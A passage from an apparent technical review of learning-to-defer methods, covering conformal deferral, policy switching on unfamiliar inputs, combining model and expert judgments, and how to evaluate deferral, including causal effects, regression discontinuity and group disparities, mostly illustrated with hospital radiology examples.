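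A hospital observes only whether the radiologist was right on a particular image, not which choice had the better chance of being right. If the radiologist's accuracy is exactly 0.80, a 90% set for the result of one reading must contain both "right" and "wrong", even if the hospital knows that accuracy perfectly. The set would still contain both if the model's accuracy were 0.60 and deferral were clearly the better choice. An interval for the accuracy itself would avoid this problem, but estimating one for each image requires stronger assumptions.

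### Conformal sets as a trigger for deferral

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal sets of labels to decide when to defer, without training a deferral rule. If the set for an image contains one label, the model answers. If it contains several, the system defers to the expert best at telling those labels apart. In the earlier three-label example, with the cutoff of 0.15, images B and C would get the single label "effusion", and A would get all three labels and go to an expert.

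To choose the expert, the system calculates how often each expert was right in past cases where both the right label and that expert's answer were in the set. A radiologist who is excellent at telling an effusion from atelectasis then gets the images for which the set consists of those two diagnoses, even if they are poor at finding fractures.

This measure can overstate an expert's accuracy. Suppose a radiologist read 100 images that each showed either an effusion or atelectasis, and chose the right finding on 45, the wrong one on 5, and "neither" on 50. The measure excludes the 50 "neither" answers and gives 45/50 = 90%, but the radiologist was right on only 45% of the images.

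Bary and colleagues compared their method with several that learn when to defer, including one by Verma and colleagues. The table shows the results with one of three networks, where the learned method started from an already trained classifier.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Deferred | Answers needed from each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Model alone | 91.68% | 0% | none |
| CIFAR-10H | Verma and colleagues | 99.62% | 100% | 50,000 |
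| CIFAR-10H | Bary and colleagues | 99.22% | 49% | 1,500 |
| HAM10000 | Model alone | 81.15% | 0% | none |
| HAM10000 | Verma and colleagues | 89.15% | 15% | 8,000 |
| HAM10000 | Bary and colleagues | 89.58% | 39% | 840 |

On CIFAR-10H, the learned method deferred every photograph and avoided 40 more errors per 10,000, with about 128 extra consultations for each additional error avoided. On the skin lesions, the conformal method deferred far more often, for a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Bary and colleagues attribute the extra deferrals to the learned method's better classifier, which had trained for longer.

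The conformal method's main advantage is that it needs few expert answers. To beat it reliably on CIFAR-10H, the learned method needed at least 11,407 answers per expert when it started from a trained classifier, and at least 17,196 otherwise. The paper's headline figure, a 91.3% reduction in expert answers, uses the larger number and falls to 87% with the smaller one. A hospital can also add a radiologist without retraining anything. However, the method assumes that an expert is equally good at all images with the same label, so it would treat obvious and hairline fractures alike. The skin lesion experts were simulated.

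The 90% guarantee also holds only on average over all images, so the model can be wrong on more than 10% of the images it answers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get one label and 400 get several, and the model answers only the 600. If the sets with several labels always contain the right one, all 100 mistakes that the guarantee allows can fall among the 600, and the model would be wrong on 17% of them.

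A prediction set with several labels shows that the model is unsure, but it doesn't show whether the expert would do better. A confidence threshold has the same weakness. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) therefore adds the cost of a review and the expert's error rate, and derives the point at which a review breaks even.

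### Changing policy when a case looks unfamiliar

None of these methods is reliable for an image unlike anything in the training data. For an image from a broken sensor, the system may estimate a margin of −0.15, far outside any sensible band, and still be completely wrong. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a system should switch between deferral policies when its inputs change, an approach they tested on fraud detection.

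Pearson (2024), in a thesis of the same title, describes how the switch works. The system estimates how common applications like the new one were among past frauds and among past legitimate applications, and sets a cutoff for each group. If an application falls below both cutoffs, it resembles neither group, and the system sends it to the available analyst with the best average record, because more detailed estimates of accuracy would be unreliable. All other applications go through ordinary learned deferral.

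A second method makes the change gradually. As an application becomes less familiar, the model's reported confidence falls and the estimate for each analyst moves towards that analyst's average.

The thesis tested both on synthetic bank account applications that an earlier model had flagged as suspicious. Pearson altered 20% of the test cases at random and simulated the analysts, who had time for 40% of the cases. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 cases, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056.

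| Alteration | Learned deferral only | Unfamiliar cases to analysts, rest to model | Policy switching | Gradual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.18 | 5.17 |
| Medium | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| High | 5.89 | 5.75 | 4.83 | 5.48 |

Switching reduced the cost by 18% when the alterations were large. Its cost was lower than with small alterations, presumably because strongly altered cases are easier to recognise. The gradual method still let the model decide some of the strongly altered cases. When only the numerical fields changed, switching performed about the same as learned deferral alone (5.06 against 5.07).

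Random noise is probably easier to detect than a new kind of fraud that imitates ordinary applications. The policy also depends on people handling unfamiliar cases better than the model does. A radiologist may do better with images from a new type of scanner, but can't read an image that a broken sensor has ruined.

### Using both judgments

All these policies choose either the model or an expert, and when the two are nearly tied, that choice gains very little. Suppose the model and the radiologist are each right on 80% of cases in a yes-or-no task, and their errors are independent. Accuracy is 80% whichever one decides. But both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time.

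On the remaining 32%, exactly one of them is right, and nothing so far shows which. If the system sends these cases to a second radiologist who is also right 80% of the time, independently of the other two, it gets another 25.6% of all cases right. Overall accuracy rises to 89.6%, the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ.

The gain depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that all three readers misread certain images and err independently on the rest, with each reader still right 80% of the time overall.

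| Share of images that mislead everyone | First two agree | Right when they agree | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 94.1% | 89.6% |
| 5% | 74.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| 10% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| 15% | 90.6% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

When readers share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A hospital can check for shared errors by measuring how often two readers agree. If each is right 80% of the time but they agree on much more than 68% of cases, their errors are not independent. The radiologist should also read the image before seeing the model's answer, because people tend to repeat a model's mistakes when they see its prediction first.

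When several experts are available, the system also has to choose how many to ask. Nalisnick's *Learning to Defer to One, Multiple, or a Population of Expert(s)* describes conformal sets of experts, which contain the best expert for a case with a chosen probability. The set can be small when one specialist is clearly best, and it grows when several are close. The system then combines their answers, for example by a vote. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (2026) develops "top-k" deferral, which consults several experts instead of one.

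The system can also leave more decisions to people and help them decide. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), the system defers some cases outright and shows the person a conformal set of plausible labels for the others. In experiments with photographs from CIFAR-100, people trusted these sets more than a single prediction and found them more useful. Some sets were very large, but deferring the hardest cases keeps the rest shorter. However, ratings of trust and usefulness alone don't show that the sets make people more accurate.

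### Asking a question or correcting an answer

Sometimes the system can decide for itself if it learns one more fact. In the earlier pneumonia example, that fact was whether the patient had a cough, and a system that asked a nurse about it could be as accurate as the radiologist. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes such clarification from deferral, because the system keeps control of the decision. The best question is the one whose answer most reduces the uncertainty that matters for the decision, and this may not be the question the system is least sure about. For example, the system may have no idea what the patient's occupation is, yet knowing it may make no difference to the diagnosis.

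A system can also ask for the expert's answer and then adjust it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, published in October 2026, studies this for numerical predictions. Suppose a model's temperature forecast has an expected squared error of 4. An outside forecaster is always 3 degrees too high and also makes random errors with a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. A system that had to adopt this forecast unchanged would never pay for it. If the system can subtract 3 degrees, the expected squared error falls to 1, and the forecast is worth buying for any fee below 4 − 1 = 3.

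The system chooses the expert and a correction formula before it sees the expert's answer. The formula can treat large disagreements between that answer and the model's prediction differently from small ones. After each round the system learns the true value and improves the formula, but it can learn about an expert only from answers it has requested. A useful expert may look worthless at first because the correction is still poor, and the system might stop consulting that expert before it learns a better correction. The method reduces this risk by favouring experts whose corrected error is still uncertain.

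On one simulated and three weather datasets, the method's total cost, including fees, was between 1.7% and 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that adopt the expert's answer unchanged. A simpler rule for choosing whom to ask did equally well on three of the four datasets when it corrected the answers in the same way, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the corrections. On one weather dataset, multiplying the fee by 50 reduced the share of rounds with a consultation from 96% to 0.1% and the method's lead over the best competitor from 7.7% to 0.2%.

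The experts in these tests were other models and simulated sensors. A radiologist who reports too many effusions has a similar predictable bias, and a system could discount those reports. But a radiologist, unlike a sensor, might respond to being corrected by compensating or taking less care. The system also learned the true value after every round, which hospitals often can't do.

### The case for a simple rule

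Combining judgments takes much more of the experts' time than choosing between them. In the example with two radiologists, every case needs one human reading and 32% need a second, for an average of 1.32 readings per case. Compared with using the model alone, combining judgments takes about 14 readings for each error avoided if errors are independent, 17 if 10% of images mislead everyone, and 26 if 15% do. At a consultation cost of 0.05, it is worthwhile in the first two situations but not in the third.

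A hospital can limit the number of extra readings by combining judgments only within the band. For the 1,000 near-ties among the 10,000 evenly spread cases, this would take 1,320 readings. If the model and both radiologists were about 80% accurate on these cases, combining their judgments would avoid about 96 errors if their mistakes were independent and about 69 if 10% of images misled all three. A perfect choice between the model and one radiologist would avoid only five, so defaulting to the model adds very few errors when experts have no time to spare. If they do have time, a second opinion is a better use of it than a more precise estimate of the margin.

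Defaulting to the model loses little accuracy only if the cases really are near-ties. Suppose a hospital has 200 images of suspected lung nodules, and the model and the radiologist each average 80%. If the hospital uses only these averages, the estimated margin is zero, so every image falls in the band and goes to the model. But the radiologist may be right on 95% of the 100 large nodules and 65% of the 100 small ones, while the model is right on 80% of both. Sending the large ones to the radiologist would then give 175 right answers instead of 160. The default loses 7.5 percentage points, although a band with w = 0.02 seemed to limit the loss to 2. If a large share of cases falls within the band, the hospital should first suspect that its estimates are too coarse.

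## How can one measure whether cases are handed over in the right place?

A hospital that uses deferral will want to know whether the right images reach the radiologist. System accuracy, the share of all final answers that are right, can't show this on its own, because systems with similar accuracy can divide the work very differently. On the SVHN house numbers, for example, one model kept 79% of the photographs and another kept 27%.

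System accuracy is more informative when compared with the accuracy of the model alone, the expert alone and random deferral. If the model is right on 80% of images and the radiologist on 90%, deferring a random half to the radiologist gives 85%. A system that defers half of the images and reaches only 85% has therefore gained nothing from choosing which ones to defer.

### What accuracy-coverage curves leave out

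An accuracy-coverage curve plots the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps against the share it keeps. Many papers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk-coverage curve. In the notation used here, the definition in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) is

error rate on kept cases = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} ] / P(r(x) = 0)

A good curve shows that the model is usually right when it is confident. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a language model was wrong on 7.31% of 1,218 test prompts, but on only 2.56% of the 80% it was most confident about, which implies that it was right on 73.7% of the remaining 243. Deferring those prompts helps only if the expert is right on more than 73.7% of them, and the curve does not measure the expert's accuracy. When a related model passed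 its least confident 10% to another language model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy fell from 94.09% to 92.94%.

Mozannar and Sontag got a similar result on CIFAR-100. Their simulated expert was right 94% of the time on ten of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. The model classified 89% of the photographs itself and was right on 82.35% of those, while an ordinary network of similar design was right on 79.28% of all photographs. But the expert was right on only 47.36% of the deferred photographs, so the whole system was right on 78.67% of all photographs, slightly less than the ordinary network.

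Researchers often reduce a risk-coverage curve to the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that this area estimates the expected error rate on the cases the model keeps if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. If a hospital's radiologist can read at most a quarter of the images, the model must handle at least 75% of them, but coverages below 75% make up three quarters of the range the area averages over.

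The area also gives a lot of weight to confident mistakes. With 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) instead counts the errors on kept cases as a share of all cases, which lowers this ratio to two. The area under the new curve is

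(1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²

Here acc is the model's accuracy, and the AUROC measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither depends on the expert, so the result is the same whether the model defers to a specialist or to someone who guesses.

These areas are still useful for comparing models when the expert is about equally accurate on every case. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three language models this way. The largest had a higher calibration error but was the best at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. It was right on 94.72% of the answers in its most confident 80%, compared with 93.24% and 92.53% for the smaller two.

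### The effect on deferred cases

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, analyse deferral in the way that medical researchers analyse a treatment. Each deferred case has two possible results, one if the expert answers and one if the model does. The effect of deferring it is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. If the model has also answered the deferred cases, both results are known, and the average effect is

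effect on deferred cases = expert's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them

The kept cases have the same answers with or without deferral, so

gain in system accuracy = share deferred × effect on deferred cases

Suppose a hospital defers 200 of 1,000 images to a radiologist, who is right on 170 of them, and the model would have been right on 150. The effect is 10 percentage points, and system accuracy rises by 2 points. Dividing the change in system accuracy by the share of cases deferred gives the effect. In the example with Gemma, accuracy fell by 1.15 points when the model handed 10% of prompts to Gemma, so Gemma was about 11.5 points less accurate than the model on those prompts.

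Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on synthetic data, CIFAR-10H photographs, galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo, offensive tweets and chest X-rays. The table shows the tweet results for the method with the highest accuracy on that dataset.

| Coverage | Effect on deferred tweets | Gain in system accuracy | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none deferred | 0 | 87.8% |
| 90% | 29.5 points | 3.0 points | 90.8% |
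| 80% | 23.2 points | 4.5 points | 92.3% |
| 70% | 17.2 points | 5.2 points | 93.0% |
| 50% | 9.1 points | 4.6 points | 92.4% |
| 0% | 3.1 points | 3.0 points | 90.8% |

Deferring a tenth of the tweets raises accuracy as much as deferring all of them. The effect is largest at 90% coverage because the system defers the highest-scoring tweets first, but accuracy is highest at 70%. Someone who chose the coverage with the largest effect would therefore defer too few tweets.

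In the table, going from 90% to 80% coverage defers another 10% of the tweets and adds 1.5 points of accuracy, so deferral raises accuracy on those tweets by about 15 points on average. The average gain on the next 10% is about 7 points, and going from 70% to 50% coverage lowers accuracy. If each consultation costs 0.10, the best coverage in the table is 80%.

On Galaxy Zoo, the model was right on 84.3% of the images and the person on 74.3%. With the best method, deferring 20% of the images raised overall accuracy to 85.6%, a gain of 6.8 points on the deferred images. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this large if deferral had no effect, was 0.047. Palomba and colleagues tested 665 hypotheses and therefore required a p-value below about 0.000075, so they conclude that deferral would not improve on the model alone, although their data do not rule out a small benefit.

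On each of the other four datasets, the best method had a clear positive effect when it deferred a small share of cases. But a positive effect on deferred cases does not show that the model should have kept the rest. To check that, a hospital needs the radiologist's answers on a sample of the images the model kept.

### When only one answer is known

Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable, perhaps because the model is expensive to run or its owner won't share them with an outside auditor. Conversely, if a hospital's radiologists used to read every image and a model now handles some, the hospital doesn't know what the radiologists would have answered on those.

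Palomba and colleagues propose using regression discontinuity, which compares cases just below the cutoff with cases just above it. Suppose a system defers an image to a radiologist if its deferral score is at least 0.50. Images with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 should be about equally difficult, but the model answers the first and the radiologist the second. If the model is right on 78% of images just below the cutoff and the radiologist on 84% just above it, deferral raises accuracy near the cutoff by about 6 points.

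In practice, researchers fit a line to the results on each side and compare the two lines at the cutoff. The difference estimates

local effect = E[ a(x) − q(x) | score = cutoff ]

where q(x) is the probability that the model's actual answer is right.

The method relies on a continuity assumption: at the cutoff, the average accuracy the model would have and the average accuracy the expert would have must both change smoothly with the score. If all the images from an old, blurry scanner had scores just above 0.50, the radiologist might look worse than the model only because those images went to the radiologist.

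Palomba and colleagues warn that the assumption could also fail if experts try harder on deferred cases, as the participants in the Serengeti study may have done. Their framework also assumes that deferring one case does not change the result on another, which is false if each reading tires the radiologist.

Nobody can verify the continuity assumption directly, but some checks can reveal problems:

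- The number of cases should not jump at the cutoff.
- The comparison should find no effect at false cutoffs, where the same reader answers on both sides.
- It should also find no effect on something that deferral cannot change, such as the patient's age.

Galaxy Zoo failed the first two checks, probably because most of its scores were close to a single value. The X-ray data passed the false-cutoff test, but the number of cases jumped at the cutoffs for 40% and 50% coverage, near where the system was most accurate.

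In the synthetic data, the expert is better on some cases and the model on others. The table shows results for the asymmetric softmax, the most accurate method on these data.

| Coverage | Local effect | Significant? | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.356 | Yes | 84.6% |
| 40% | −0.345 | No | 90.0% |
| 50% | +0.288 | No | 89.2% |
| 60% | +0.485 | Yes | 85.3% |

At 20% coverage, the expert is about 36 points less accurate than the model on cases at the cutoff, so the system defers too many cases. At 60% coverage, the expert is about 49 points more accurate on cases at the cutoff, so the system defers too few.

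Most local effects on real data were not significant. One exception was the method in the table of tweets, with a local effect of +0.348 at 90% coverage. The accuracies in that table suggest a smaller effect, between +0.15 and +0.30, if the score ranks the tweets well. Both estimates are positive, so the system should have deferred more tweets.

### How to read the local effect

Let e(t) be the local effect at cutoff t, and let f(t) be the density of scores there. Raising the cutoff by a small amount δ moves about f(t) · δ of all cases from the expert to the model, which changes system accuracy by

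−e(t) · f(t) · δ

Raising the cutoff improves accuracy if e(t) is negative, and lowering it improves accuracy if e(t) is positive. At the best cutoff neither change helps, so e(t) = 0. If each consultation costs c, every case moved to the model also saves c, and the best cutoff has e(t) = c. This agrees with the rule Soen and colleagues state for a fixed model. If the radiologist doesn't have time for every case worth deferring, e(t) should be larger than c.

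For a cutoff to be the best one, the local effect must be zero there, and the expert must be better than the model just above the cutoff and worse just below it. The second condition is needed because the effect can also be zero at the worst cutoff if the score ranks cases in the wrong order.

In the synthetic data, the best cutoff seems to lie between the cutoffs for 40% and 50% coverage, but the estimated effect is far from zero at both. The data have one region that favours the expert and another that favours the model, so the margin may jump from negative to positive with few near-ties in between. In that case, looking for the change of sign is better than looking for an effect of zero. The continuity assumption would fail at the jump.

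The average effect at the cutoff can also be zero when some cases there should be deferred and others kept. Suppose 200 images have scores at the cutoff. The radiologist is 10 percentage points more accurate than the model on the 100 that show opacities, and 10 points less accurate on the 100 that show fractures. The local effect is zero, but keeping or deferring all 200 causes ten more errors on average than deferring only the opacities, and moving the cutoff cannot separate the two groups.

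Measuring a small effect takes many cases near the cutoff. If the model and the radiologist are both right about 80% of the time there, estimating the difference between them to within 5 points takes about 490 cases on each side, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 3,070. Fitting a sloping line on each side takes roughly four times as many cases. The X-ray test set had only about 880 images, and even an estimated local effect of 35 points for one method was not statistically significant.

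A hospital could avoid the continuity assumption by assigning near-ties at random. Suppose 1,000 images have margins spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, and the hospital sends a random half to the radiologist. This adds about five errors compared with the optimal rule, and it lets the hospital measure the average effect of deferring these images to within about 5 percentage points. Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical and unethical. The ethical objection seems weaker for near-ties, because the hospital does not know whether the model or the radiologist is better on them. However, the hospital would need good estimates of the margins to find the near-ties.

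### Different effects in different groups

Palomba and colleagues also calculated the effect on deferred chest X-rays separately for men and women. The results for the most accurate method were as follows.

| Coverage | Effect for men | Effect for women |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.7 points | 10.6 points |
| 60% | 15.5 points | 14.0 points |
| 80% | 26.2 points | 14.5 points |
| 90% | 26.1 points | 7.9 points |

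Their conclusion that deferral benefits male patients but not female patients is too strong, because all the effects for women in the table are positive. The effects at 40% and 60% coverage have p-values between 0.0006 and 0.0007, which are small but above the strict threshold for 665 tests.

Finding that only one effect is significant also does not show that the two effects differ. At 60% coverage, the published p-values imply that the effects for men and women differ by 1.5 points, give or take about 11. At 90% coverage, the difference is 18 points, give or take about 16, which would be significant if this were the only comparison. Women may benefit less when the system defers few images, but the evidence is weak.

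The effect of deferral within each group can also be misleading without the final error rates. If the model is already very accurate for one group, deferral has little to correct there, and a smaller benefit may not be unfair. A negative effect is more worrying because it means deferral made the answers for that group worse.

Mozannar and Sontag found that combining a model with a fair expert can make the disparity in errors between groups much larger. On 24,783 tweets, they measured how often each system wrongly flagged harmless tweets as offensive or hateful. The disparity is the rate of these errors for tweets in African-American English minus the rate for other tweets. It was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert with the same accuracy on both groups. But when they trained two networks separately and compared their confidence to decide when to defer, the combined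 system had a disparity of 0.449.

Deferral can widen the disparity between groups if the expert corrects errors mainly in one group. Suppose the model wrongly flags 40 of 100 harmless tweets in one dialect and 20 of 100 in another, a disparity of 0.20. It is confident about its errors in the first dialect, so it defers none of them, but it defers all 20 wrongly flagged tweets in the second. If the expert wrongly flags only one of those 20, the rates become 40% and 1%. The disparity almost doubles to 0.39, even though the system makes fewer errors in total and the first group is no worse off than before.

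System accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem. With the fair expert, the three methods that Mozannar and Sontag compared had accuracies between 93.2% and 93.6%, but their disparities ranged from 0.29 to 0.45. A less fair expert sometimes made the system fairer. When the simulated expert made more errors on tweets that were not in African-American English, the confidence-based system had a disparity of 0.151, lower than the classifier's. A hospital or platform therefore has to measure disparities in the final answers, because it cannot infer them from the model and the expert separately.

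The groups can also be types of error in a text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a cascade of three models that look for different kinds of false or unsupported statements. For three kinds, the cascade was most accurate when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of all items. For another kind, every amount of deferral tested lowered accuracy.

### Ranking cases by the benefit of deferral

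A risk-coverage curve ranks cases by how likely the model is to be right. *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (Ponomarev, 2026) instead ranks them by the expected benefit of giving them to the expert. The system can then change its coverage by moving the cutoff, without retraining. Ponomarev also proposes a single measure of how well a method uses the strengths and weaknesses of both the model and the expert, and works out the measure's best theoretical value. The new method outperformed earlier ones on CIFAR-10H.

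The best possible value is a useful comparison only if a rule could reach it without knowing the results in advance. Suppose the model and the expert are each right with probability 0.8 on every case, and their errors are independent. Someone who already knew every result could defer the 16% of cases on which only the expert is right and reach 96% accuracy. A rule that must decide beforehand cannot do better than 80%, because every case has a margin of zero. The comparison should therefore be with a ranking by the true margin, which researchers know only in simulations.

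A good ranking can also come with a bad cutoff. In a simulation by Montreuil and colleagues, the asymmetric softmax always ranked the experts correctly but kept only 33% of cases, when the optimal share was 40%. The original softmax also ranked them perfectly but kept 24%. An evaluation that scored only the ranking would have missed both errors.

### What to report

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) reports several measures, along with results at many thresholds, because no single number captures how good a deferring system is. For a hospital, the most useful starting point is the coverage and the accuracy of the model, the radiologist and the whole system on the same images. The hospital should then report the effect on deferred images and the local effect at the cutoff, both with their uncertainty, and compare the local effect with the cost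 of a consultation. For each important group of patients, it should report the effect and the final rates of missed disease and false alarms. If one of these errors is more harmful than the other, it should calculate the effects as differences in expected loss instead of accuracy.

The hospital can also measure how easily the decisions could change, which the figures above don't cover. It can add a small amount to every estimated margin and count the images whose assignment changes. This tests how errors in the estimates of both the radiologist's and the model's accuracy would affect the assignments.

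Suppose a system handles 10,000 images and defers 4,000 of them. Of the images it keeps, 150 have estimated margins spread between −0.01 and 0, and 1,200 share an estimated margin of −0.015. Of those it defers, 140 have estimated margins between 0 and 0.01, and 160 have estimated margins between 0.01 and 0.02.

| Change in every margin | Images that move | Images the radiologist reads | Extra errors if the original estimates were right |
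|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 300 to the model | 3,700 | about 3 |
| −0.01 | 140 to the model | 3,860 | about 1 |
| +0.01 | 150 to the radiologist | 4,150 | about 1 |
| +0.02 | 1,350 to the radiologist | 5,350 | about 19 |

A test with changes of only 0.01 would miss the group of 1,200 images. The changes should be at least as large as the uncertainty in the estimates, which is about 0.04 if the radiologist's accuracy is estimated from 400 checked readings. The hospital can also use Fang and Nalisnick's prediction sets to count the images for which the deferral decision is uncertain.

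Some changes affect more than borderline cases, so the hospital should also retrain the system with slightly different settings and compare the assignments. When Wundram and Baumgartner trained learned deferral methods to detect glaucoma, slight changes in the cost setting led to large differences in how many photographs the systems deferred. On altered photographs, lowering the cost of deferral sometimes made one method defer less. Even retraining with the same settings can change the assignments. In Montreuil and colleagues' simulation, a system trained with PiCCE chose the best expert 66% of the time on average across training runs that differed only in their random starting point, but only 50% of the time after one of those runs.
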